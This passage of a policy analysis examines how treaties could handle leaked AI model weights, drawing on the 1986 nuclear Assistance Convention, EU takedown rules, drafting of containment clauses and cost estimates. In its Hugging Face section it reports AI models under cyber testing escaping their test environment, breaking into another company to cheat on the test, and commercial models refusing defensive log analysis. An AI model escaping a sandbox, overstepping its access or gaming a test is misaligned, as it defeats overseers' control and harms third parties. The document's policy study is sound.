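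The state of origin should write the public version before it sends the first private warning, because private warnings leak. In December 2026, three days passed between the government's first announcement and the companies' explanation, and people speculated in the meantime. An early statement could be short and cover what happened, who is at risk, what they should do now, and when the next update will come. Some recipients won't have the staff to follow even good advice, and states in that position may also need technical help.

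## What help could states owe one another under a treaty like the 1986 Assistance Convention?

If attackers use a leaked model against a country whose national cyber defence team has five people, the government may need analysts, software and computing power from abroad. No treaty obliges other states to provide them, or even to answer a request for them. The Assistance Convention requires states to answer requests for help after a nuclear accident, and most of its clauses could be adapted to leaked weights.

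### What the convention requires

States adopted the convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect the following February. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* reports 128 parties, including four international organizations such as the World Health Organization.

Under Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a party that needs help can ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, or the IAEA itself. It can ask even if the accident started outside its territory, so a country downwind of another country's reactor has the same right to ask as the country that owns the reactor. The requesting state should specify what it needs or, if it doesn't know yet, work this out with the helper.

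A state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it can help, and on what terms. A state that refuses on the same day has fully complied, and it does not have to give reasons. The convention does not define "promptly" in hours.

This duty is weak but has some value. A government that gets no reply in an emergency doesn't know whether to wait or ask someone else, while one that gets a quick refusal at least knows not to wait.

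The other clauses mostly cover matters that states would otherwise have to negotiate during the emergency. Unless they agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the help within its territory, while the helper appoints someone to supervise its own staff and equipment. Every party must have a contact point that others can reach at any time. Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed help, and the helper must try to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about the help.

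The IAEA acts mainly as a broker. It forwards requests to states that may have what is needed and coordinates the response if the requesting state wants that. It can also provide resources for an initial assessment of the accident. Between emergencies, it helps states write plans and train staff.

A state can provide help for free. When deciding whether to charge, it must consider factors including where the accident started and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must reimburse it, even when the accident happened in a third country.

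The requesting state must also give foreign helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits over what they do on duty. If they injure someone or damage property in its territory, it cannot sue them, and it must handle and pay other people's claims against them. It must also compensate the helpers for their own injuries and lost equipment. These claims rules do not cover wilful misconduct. When states join, they can opt out of the immunities and the claims rules, or exclude gross negligence from the claims rules, so a cautious state would check the requesting state's declarations before sending anyone.

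### How often states have used it

Within the limits of its capabilities, each party must tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials it could lend. It can do this through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register that the IAEA's members decided to create in 2000. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists the kinds of help a state can register, such as decontamination, measuring people's radiation doses and analysing samples of soil or food.

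RANET reached 30 members in 2016, according to the IAEA, and 43 by March 2024, according to Gulf Today (2024). That is about a third of the convention's 124 state parties. Registering does not commit a country to help in a particular case. The United Arab Emirates, for example, puts each request through its own approval process.

Between 2005 and 2019, the IAEA recorded 3,065 events that involved or might have involved nuclear or radioactive material. It offered its services to states 124 times and sent 22 assistance missions, about one for every 140 events. It never sent more than three in a year, and in two years it sent none. Many of the events probably needed no outside help, since the total includes some that the agency learned of only from earthquake alerts or the news. The figures also don't include the number of requests that states refused or ignored, so they are of little use in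 judging how well the duty to answer works.

Some of this help is small. In October 2010, a Mexican team from the network inspected a caesium-137 source that had been recovered in San Pedro Sula, Honduras. The source was of a type used in cancer treatment.

Ukraine's requests after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 led to a much larger response. More than three years later, the IAEA (2025) was still reporting to its Board of Governors on its progress in answering them. By mid-2025 it had coordinated deliveries worth more than €19 million, and by April 2026 the total had passed €25 million, according to New Kerala's *IAEA and Ukraine Sign Energy Reconstruction Deal on Chornobyl Anniversary*.

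Much of this was practical equipment. The EU and Sweden paid for a truck for a state company that manages radioactive material for hospitals and industry. Denmark, Germany, Italy and Japan funded a batch that included ventilation devices for a hospital and a radiation counter for the Rivne nuclear plant, according to an IAEA statement on ReliefWeb. This was a long programme during a war, so it is limited evidence of how states respond to a sudden accident. But it does show that an international agency can match a list of needs with willing donors, and that those donors may be neither the state that asks for help nor the state that caused the problem.

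### Rewriting the clauses for leaked weights

The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the 1986 text, not existing law.

| Assistance Convention | Possible rule for leaked weights |
|---|---|
| Any party can ask for help, wherever the accident began | A state under attack can ask before it knows which model the attacker is using or where it came from |
| A state that receives a request must answer promptly | The answer comes within a day or two, even if it is no |
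| The requesting state directs the work in its territory | It decides which computers and logs foreign analysts may open, including those who work remotely |
| Parties tell the IAEA what they could lend | States register analysts, computing power, testing laboratories and access to models |
| Both sides protect confidential information | The duty covers attack logs, fingerprints and unrepaired software flaws |
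| Helpers have immunity | Analysts get written permission, so that opening a hospital's computers is not a crime in either country |
| The requesting state handles damage claims | It bears the risk if an emergency patch breaks something, except in cases of wilful misconduct |
| The requesting state returns borrowed equipment | Helpers give access to models but do not hand over the files |

The last row matters because a state could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a borrowed file, and its servers may be easier to break into than the developer's. It is safer for the developer to run the model on its own machines and let the other state's defenders send it questions.

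States given access to a model could use it to check software that nobody else will. After a leak, a developer searching for flaws would probably start with widely used products and might never look at a tax system that one small country wrote for itself. With the leaked model, that country's defenders could see what an attacker using the same model could find. A stronger model might find more, and would give them a lead over the attacker.

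States could also ask for fingerprint tests of a suspicious service or a seized file. The requesting state, like a hosting platform, would need only the result, not the fingerprint itself.

Forensic analysts are harder to supply. They have to find out how an attacker got in, what was taken and whether the attacker still has access, which requires experience and, ideally, the local language. Someone also has to install emergency patches, as WannaCry showed, so a state with a small staff may benefit more from ten technicians than from another list of patches.

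The clause on damage claims would matter for this kind of work. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. A company that expected to pay for damage on that scale would hesitate to rush out a patch for a foreign government. But if it had no liability, it would have less reason to test the patch first. Keeping it liable for gross negligence, as the convention lets states do, seems a sensible compromise.

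A leaked model could also cause many emergencies at once. After a radiation accident, most countries usually have experts to spare. If thousands of criminals have the same model, 50 states might ask for analysts in the same week, and the states with the best analysts would want to keep them at home. A rule like the convention's would let them refuse, and many probably would.

A treaty should rely as far as possible on help that a state can share and still use itself. An analyst can work in only one country at a time, but 50 countries can install the same patch or use the same detection rule. Access to a model is in between, because each additional user takes up some computing power.

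### Cyber assistance that already exists

States have already agreed on something similar for cyberattacks, though only as a voluntary norm. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts recommended that states respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to limit attacks coming from their own territory. The General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the group's report. Since 2024 the UN has also run a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which states could use from the first day to send requests about leaked models.

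The norm is broader than the Assistance Convention in that it also covers the country an attack comes from. If a gang ran a leaked model on rented servers in a third state, the victim could ask that state to intervene. But a government that ignores the request breaks no binding rule. The norm also would not cover an attack on an ordinary company or a leak that has not yet led to an attack.

The EU has gone further for its own members. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, it has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies contracted to help during serious incidents. Member states, EU institutions and some associated countries outside the EU can request this help and should get an answer within 48 hours. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve with €36 million over three years, so a country does not have to find the money before getting help.

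The reserve is more dependable than RANET, because a state can withdraw the help it has registered, whereas a company under contract has already agreed to come. However, the reserve is mainly for attacks on important sectors such as energy and health. It could help a hospital attacked with a leaked model, but it is less clear that it could be used to trace copies of the weights before anyone had used them. Most countries also cannot use the reserve.

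Costa Rica had no such arrangement when the ransomware group Conti attacked it in April 2022. The attacks hit nearly 30 public bodies, including the finance ministry, and on May 8 the new president declared a national emergency. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped, with Spain providing software to protect computers against ransomware. In March 2023, 11 months after the first attack, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including a new security operations centre.

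Costa Rica got substantial help without any treaty, which weakens the case for a new one. But it is a stable democracy with close ties to the United States, and its attackers were a notorious Russian-speaking gang. A country with fewer allies might have received much less. The largest sum also came too late for the emergency, although it may help with the next one.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion showed

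An incident in July 2026 tested some of these ideas on a company, though nobody stole model weights. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype could attack computer systems, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

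Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the intrusion began on July 11 and ended on July 13, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified itself on July 21, ten days after the intrusion began. The title of James (2026), *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, refers to this delay.

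OpenAI was slow mainly because it did not know what its models had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from the company's own investigation. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on July 19, and the next day the company found evidence that its own models were responsible. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had realized this earlier, closer to the July 16 disclosure, and that the two companies first spoke on July 20. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies.

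If OpenAI's dates are right, nine of the ten days passed before it noticed the incident, so a stricter duty to notify would have saved one day at most. The Assistance Convention handles such delays well because a state can ask for help without knowing where the accident began.

A treaty on leaked weights could also let a victim ask every party to have its AI developers search their records. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, it had extracted technical traces of the attack from its logs. If it had been able to send them to all the leading developers at once, OpenAI might have recognized its own models several days earlier. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The same request would help a state under attack from an unknown model, because the model's developer might not yet have noticed that its weights had leaked.

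Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI to help with its defence. Its staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to James, these models included Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and other credentials in the logs never left the company.

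The computing power for this kind of work is cheap. If a model processed 2,000 tokens for each event, the whole log would come to

17,000 × 2,000 = 34 million tokens.

At 1,000 tokens per second, a single server with eight H100 processors would need about nine and a half hours, which would cost less than $250 at $24 an hour. Even ten runs would cost the analysts less than $2,500, but Hugging Face lacked permission at first.

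OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders wider use of its models for security work. It announced this on July 21, five days after the disclosure and well after Hugging Face had contained the attack. A state that asked for access to a model after a leak could lose just as much time unless the provider had already approved its defenders.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes that a defender prove who they are, where the logs came from and why they need the analysis, so that the provider can make a narrow exception. OpenMined is a non-profit promoting its own technology, but governments could do much of this without it. Each state could maintain a list of its approved defenders and share it with providers, who would then only have to check a name. A corrupt or hostile government might list its own hackers,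 so providers would still have to monitor what listed people do.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded to the refusals by saying that the safeguards had impaired defence and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. This is good advice for small states too, although the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones and attackers can get them just as easily.

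Export rules could also stop a state from giving foreign defenders access to a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The order came three days after Fable 5's launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The block on Fable 5 cannot have lasted long, since Hugging Face tried the model in July. But a similar order in the weeks after a leak could cut off foreign defenders when they most needed the model. A state that promised access in a treaty would have to issue the necessary licences in advance.

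### Who should pay?

Under the Assistance Convention, the state that asks for help pays for it unless the helper waives the cost. For leaked weights this can seem unfair, because the country under attack may have no AI industry and no say in how a foreign company guards its files, while the state of origin gains tax revenue and influence from that company. Making the state of origin pay would also give it a reason to enforce better security. A poor country that expects a large bill may not ask for help, and criminals can then use its computers to attack other countries.

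There are also good arguments against making a state pay for the consequences of every leak it reports. It would have a reason to keep quiet, or to deny that the model came from one of its companies. It may itself be a victim, for instance if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, and would then be paying for harm the thief caused. It would often be hard to prove that an attacker used the leaked model and not one of the many open-weight models. A country that had ignored free repairs for months could also pass on the cost of its own neglect.

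If the state that asks for help pays, nobody has to prove any of this before the analysts set off. That state would also have a reason to ask only for what it needs. These advantages matter in an emergency, when arguing over fault wastes time, and may be why the convention's drafters chose this rule. Any claim for compensation against the state of origin could come later.

Who should pay probably depends on the kind of help. The state of origin should make sure that the developer provides fingerprint tests, detection rules and access to its models for free, whoever was at fault. Most of these can come only from the developer, and providing them to each additional country costs it little.

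Analysts are more expensive, and a common fund could pay for them. Each state would contribute every year according to how much advanced AI development it hosts, so reporting a leak would not raise its contribution. A developer's carelessness would not raise it either, unless the fund charged the state more after an audit found poor security. It would be better to base that increase on the audit than on the leak, since states would otherwise have a reason to hide leaks.

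Such a fund need not be large. Suppose 30 countries each need five analysts for 30 days, at $1,500 per analyst per day. The total is

30 × 5 × 30 × $1,500 = $6.75 million,

a few percent at most of what it costs to develop a leading model. These figures are only illustrative, and after a serious leak there might not be 150 suitable analysts available at any price.

Rebuilding a country's defences costs far more. If each of the 30 countries received the $25 million that the United States promised Costa Rica, the total would be $750 million. Few states would agree to that in advance, and much of the money would go toward repairing weaknesses that existed long before the leak. A fund limited to the first weeks of an emergency would be more realistic, with rebuilding left to national budgets and voluntary donors, as in Ukraine and Costa Rica.

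## How could containment duties be written so that they bind, and when are they worth their cost?

A treaty duty binds in practice only if it specifies who must do what by when, so that other states can see whether it was done. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content is probably the best model in force, because it gives removal orders a standard form, a deadline and a review. The sample clauses below borrow from it, but no state has proposed them.

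### Six drafting choices

A duty of result would require states to ensure that no copy stays online. Every party would break it within hours of a public posting, and a rule that everyone breaks gives nobody a reason to try. A duty to make "best efforts" has the opposite fault, since a state could claim to have met it after one phone call. A duty of conduct with specific steps avoids both problems:

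> *Illustration: Each party shall order every hosting platform in its jurisdiction to disable access to certified leaked weights, and shall tell the other parties when it gave the order and when the platform complied.*

A duty of result does make sense for copies held by a government's own agencies, because the government can delete those itself.

How much the treaty could interfere with ordinary AI research depends on which models it covers. The shelved US export rule of January 2025 based coverage on the computing power used in training. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as developers published larger models.

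Regulators can apply such a test before a leak, from the developer's records, but it is a poor measure of danger. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) made GLM-5.3 by training an existing model further. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A test of abilities would fit better:

> *Illustration: This agreement covers weights that their developer did not choose to publish, and derivatives of them, if a designated institute has found that the model exceeds every open-weight model in carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons.*

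The institute would have to test models before any leak and keep the results confidential, because thieves could use a public list to choose what to steal.

Time limits have to cover governments as well as platforms. The European Union's one-hour limit starts only when the order arrives, and the clock stops if the platform cannot comply for technical reasons or if the order contains obvious errors. A treaty needs an earlier deadline too:

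> *Illustration: Each party shall issue the order within six hours of receiving a certified notice, and shall require the platform to comply within one hour of receiving the order.*

Somebody also has to certify that a file is the leaked one. If developers could do this alone, one of them might target a competitor's model. A forged order could do the same damage, which is why an order under the European Union's regulation must identify the authority, give reasons and the file's exact address, and carry an electronic signature. For exact copies, the state of origin can rely on checksums. Altered copies need a fingerprint test by someone neutral:

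> *Illustration: The state of origin shall certify exact copies in a signed notice that lists their checksums, and an independent institute shall decide within 12 hours whether to certify an altered copy, which the platform shall suspend in the meantime.*

Uploaders need a quick appeal, because fingerprint tests can flag lawful models. When an EU country sends an order to a platform based in another, the uploader has 48 hours to ask the platform's home authority for a review, and the authority has 72 hours to decide. A wrongly removed file could therefore stay offline for five days. A treaty could be faster where mistakes are most likely:

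> *Illustration: An uploader may ask the host state's authority to review a removal, and the authority shall decide within 24 hours for an altered copy and 72 hours for an exact one.*

The regulation also exempts material that people publish for research or journalism. For weights, a research exemption would be a large loophole, because the file works the same for everyone who downloads it, whatever the uploader's purpose. A treaty could instead exempt test results and articles about the model.

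Finally, the duties should end once they no longer achieve anything:

> *Illustration: These duties end 12 months after the certified notice, or earlier if the institute finds that an open-weight model matches the leaked model's covered abilities, not counting the leaked model and its derivatives.*

Without the last few words, a thief could end the duties by posting the file. Ordinary law on theft and trade secrets would still apply after the end date.

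### The first 72 hours of a public posting

Suppose someone posts a leaked 1.56-terabyte model on a platform in a party state. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* gives that size for the open-weight model Kimi K3.

| Hour | Event | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An anonymous user posts the weights | Nothing yet |
| 4 | The developer finds the file and matches its checksums | Nothing yet |
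| 6 | The state of origin sends all parties a certified notice and privately warns software makers | Host state must issue an order by hour 12 |
| 10 | The host state sends the order | Platform must comply by hour 11 |
| 11 | The platform disables the file and keeps the download logs | Host state reports both times |
| 16 | A user posts a copy with a few changed weights on another platform | Platform suspends it; the institute decides by hour 28 |
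| 20 | A torrent appears | Nothing, because no platform stores the file |
| 30 | A platform suspends a lawful model by mistake, and its uploader appeals | Authority decides by hour 54 |
| 36 | A copy appears on a platform in a non-party state | Nothing; the parties can only ask |
| 72 | The original link is dead, but the torrent and the copy abroad are still up | Parties continue to act on new copies |

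At 1 gigabit per second, the download takes about three and a half hours, so a user who started at once could have finished well before the link was removed at hour 11. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, it takes almost 35 hours, so the same user would have had less than a third of the file by then. The removal therefore stops many home users but few professionals, at least until the torrent appears.

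The platform used only one of those 11 hours, so halving its deadline would save 30 minutes. A developer that constantly searched the main platforms for its own checksums could save most of the first four hours.

The draft has a gap at hour 20. States could add a duty to have search engines and internet providers hide links to the torrent, but the film piracy studies suggest this works only if it covers many sites at once.

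### When a state has the weights and denies it

If a foreign intelligence service copies the same model, runs it on its own processors and denies doing so, there is nobody to carry out most of the duties, even if the service's government is a party to the treaty.

| Duty | After a public posting | When a state secretly has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disable hosted files | Platforms, through their host states | Nobody, unless a copy is still on a rented server abroad |
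| Hide links | Search engines and internet providers | Nobody |
| Stop rented processors | Compute providers | Nobody, if the state uses its own |
| Preserve evidence | Platforms | Companies whose servers the thief used on the way |
| Delete copies | Every holder that a court can reach | The accused state, which denies having any |
| Warn defenders | Developer and state of origin | Developer and state of origin |
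| Answer requests for help | All parties | All parties |

Warnings and assistance still work because they don't depend on the thief, so a treaty should not delay them until someone has identified the thief.

A July 2026 dispute over AI models gives some idea of how an accusation might go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model. ComplexDiscovery reports that a Moonshot executive had already denied distillation, that China's embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded", and that several researchers doubted there had been enough time for it. This accusation concerned a company's use of a model's answers, but a government's theft of weights would be at least as hard to prove, because investigators would have no file to compare.

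One further duty could apply to a state that denies the theft:

> *Illustration: Each party shall protect advanced model weights that its agencies hold, however they obtained them, against theft, transfer and publication.*

A state could obey this clause without admitting anything, and would probably want to anyway, to keep the model from its rivals. Nobody could inspect its servers, but if the weights later appeared online and investigators traced them to that state, other parties could point to a clear breach. The clause may be the most useful in the secret case, because it aims to prevent a public posting.

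### Hosts outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The European Union's regulation partly avoids this limit by covering any platform, wherever it is based, that has a substantial connection to the EU, such as a large number of users there. But it requires platforms to remove content or block access only "in all Member States". A foreign platform can comply by hiding the file from European visitors, and anyone with a VPN can still download it.

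Parties to a treaty on weights could do the same with platforms in states that haven't joined. Their leverage would depend on whether the platform had staff, assets or paying customers in their territory. A group that included the United States and the EU would have some influence over most commercial platforms, but little over those that serve only their home market.

Deleting the file directly from a foreign server is legally much harder. A state normally needs another state's consent before its officials act there. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets investigators open data stored in another member country in two cases, when the data is public or when someone with lawful authority over it consents. It says nothing about deleting it. Australia's operation against ZServers shows that governments sometimes delete data abroad anyway, but few would sign a treaty that allowed others to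 do this on their territory. They might accept a duty to answer:

> *Illustration: A party that wants leaked weights deleted from a server in another party's territory shall ask that party, which shall delete them, permit the deletion or refuse within 24 hours.*

### Checking compliance

Anyone can check a takedown by trying the link. An inspector could test the whole system by registering a harmless model as a decoy, posting it without warning and measuring how long each government and platform took to act. Neither method can confirm that a copy was deleted from a private disk, so a treaty that relied on such deletion would reward states that lied about it.

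The European Union's regulation also makes platforms publish yearly figures on removals, orders they could not carry out, complaints and restored files. These reports help only if someone is issuing orders. By the end of 2023, more than 18 months into the regulation, only 23 of the 27 member states had appointed an authority to issue them, and around 350 orders had been issued, according to *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024). A treaty on weights should therefore treat a state's failure to appoint an authority as a breach in itself.

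The figures should also show whose files the authorities remove. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. With model weights, authorities might similarly act quickly against foreign or little-known uploaders and slowly against large domestic companies.

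### How soon will an open-weight model catch up?

The value of removing a leaked model depends on how soon people could lawfully download something equally capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this for several major open-weight releases by counting how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it still led the open-weight models, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

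Other general estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can handle. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

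For leaks, the gap between open-weight and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the overall gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in cyber abilities at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with a closed model from February, a gap of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3.

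A model can nearly match the best closed models overall and still be far behind them in cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored about three points below the best closed model on a general index. But when American and British government testers ran it on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The institute in the sample clauses should therefore compare dangerous abilities directly before it ends the duties.

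All these estimates compare models that people can already use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who took an unreleased model could be further ahead than the estimates suggest. A sudden jump in ability also makes the lead longer. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber abilities. But if a model has been on sale for four months when it leaks and the usual gap is six months, only two months of the lead remain.

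### What is two months' delay worth?

Suppose an equal open-weight model will appear in six months, and a takedown delays casual users by two. The takedown then removes at most

2 / 6 = 1/3

of the period in which the leak gives them something new. After six months they can download the other model, so removing the leaked one achieves little. If the takedown delays only half of the casual users, the figure falls to one sixth. If the equal model will appear in three months, two months' delay removes up to two thirds of the period, but that is still only two months.

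Nobody has measured the delay for casual users, and two months is a generous assumption. For determined users, the estimated delay in the LLaMA case was 18 hours, which is 0.4% of six months.

However, an early month may be worth more than a later one if defenders use it to repair their systems. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave about 50 partner organizations early access to Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Serious flaws in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, took two weeks on average to repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

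By May 22, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 repairs from 26,153 findings, while its dashboard showed 421. At those average rates, two more months would bring about 80 to 170 more repairs. These counts leave out what the partners fixed in their own products, and many of the findings may be minor or mistaken. But the slow pace of repairs suggests that the shortage of people who can check and repair flaws limits what defenders gain from a delay.

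The duties also cost money, even in years without a leak. Staffing a contact point around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week each. At an assumed $150,000 per person, contact points in 30 countries would cost a total of $22.5 million a year. Most countries could save much of this by giving the job to an existing cybersecurity team. Mistaken removals are likely to be a bigger problem than the expense, which is a good reason to cover very few models.

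### The case against restricting access

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe because people who lose access to a model turn to informal channels, foreign providers or their own computers, where nobody can monitor them. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips past US export controls. Poorer countries would suffer most, because they lack the hardware to train their own models and depend on downloading other people's.

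By this reasoning, taking down a leaked model moves people from a platform that keeps logs to a torrent that doesn't, so investigators lose information. But the logs show only who downloaded the file, not what they did with it, and preserving them before the removal keeps most of their value. Gomes' examples concern office software and chips, so they are weak evidence of how many people would look for a deleted model. He also expects restrictions to displace less activity when people have a supervised alternative, and after a leak they could still use any open-weight model that developers had chosen to publish.

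A second objection is that restrictions hurt researchers and defenders. In July 2026, 77 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against premature limits on open-weight models. According to ComplexDiscovery, they argued that such models give defenders the same kind of tools that attackers already use. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 that month is an example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never wanted a ban, but he rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders. Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute.

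For a leak treaty, the objection is mainly about scope. If "derivative" were defined loosely enough to cover lawful models related to a leaked one, researchers could lose tools they had a right to use. The draft avoids most of this problem by excluding models that developers chose to publish and requiring a neutral test for altered copies. The draft would still deny defenders the leaked model itself, so the objection would be strong if the developer refused them supervised access or took weeks to approve it.

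*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes a middle position on planned releases. It recommends that developers publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough, and that governments also prepare for misuse. A leak skips the safety check, so only the preparation part of the plan still applies.

### The case that even a short delay matters

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and a leak could suddenly end it. Some developers already act as if even a short delay matters. Z.ai, for example, planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model first.

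Delaying a leaked model's spread by days can matter because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. If a stronger model leaked, keeping it from most criminals for even two weeks could give many users time to install the repairs.

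However, the same experiment weakens the case for containing some leaks, since attackers can already do this with a model that anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models able to build sophisticated attacks now existed outside Anthropic's control. A leaked model would add little unless it clearly outperformed GLM-5.3, so the draft covers only models that exceed every open-weight one.

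The argument looks stronger for biological weapons, because there may be no fix to install and a single attack could kill a very large number of people. Suppose 100,000 people would download the model at a steady rate over six months, and one of them would be willing and able to use it for an attack. If everyone's download were delayed by two months, the chance that this person got the model before an equally capable one became available would fall by a third. With so many lives at stake, that reduction would easily justify spending a few million dollars a year.

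But the delay would hinder someone serious about building a weapon less than others. They will look for a torrent, and an 18-hour delay would hardly change their chance of getting the model in time. It is also unclear how long the advantage would last, because AISI warns that its results for cyber abilities do not carry over to other abilities. A takedown of such a model is therefore most useful in the first hours, before a copy appears elsewhere.
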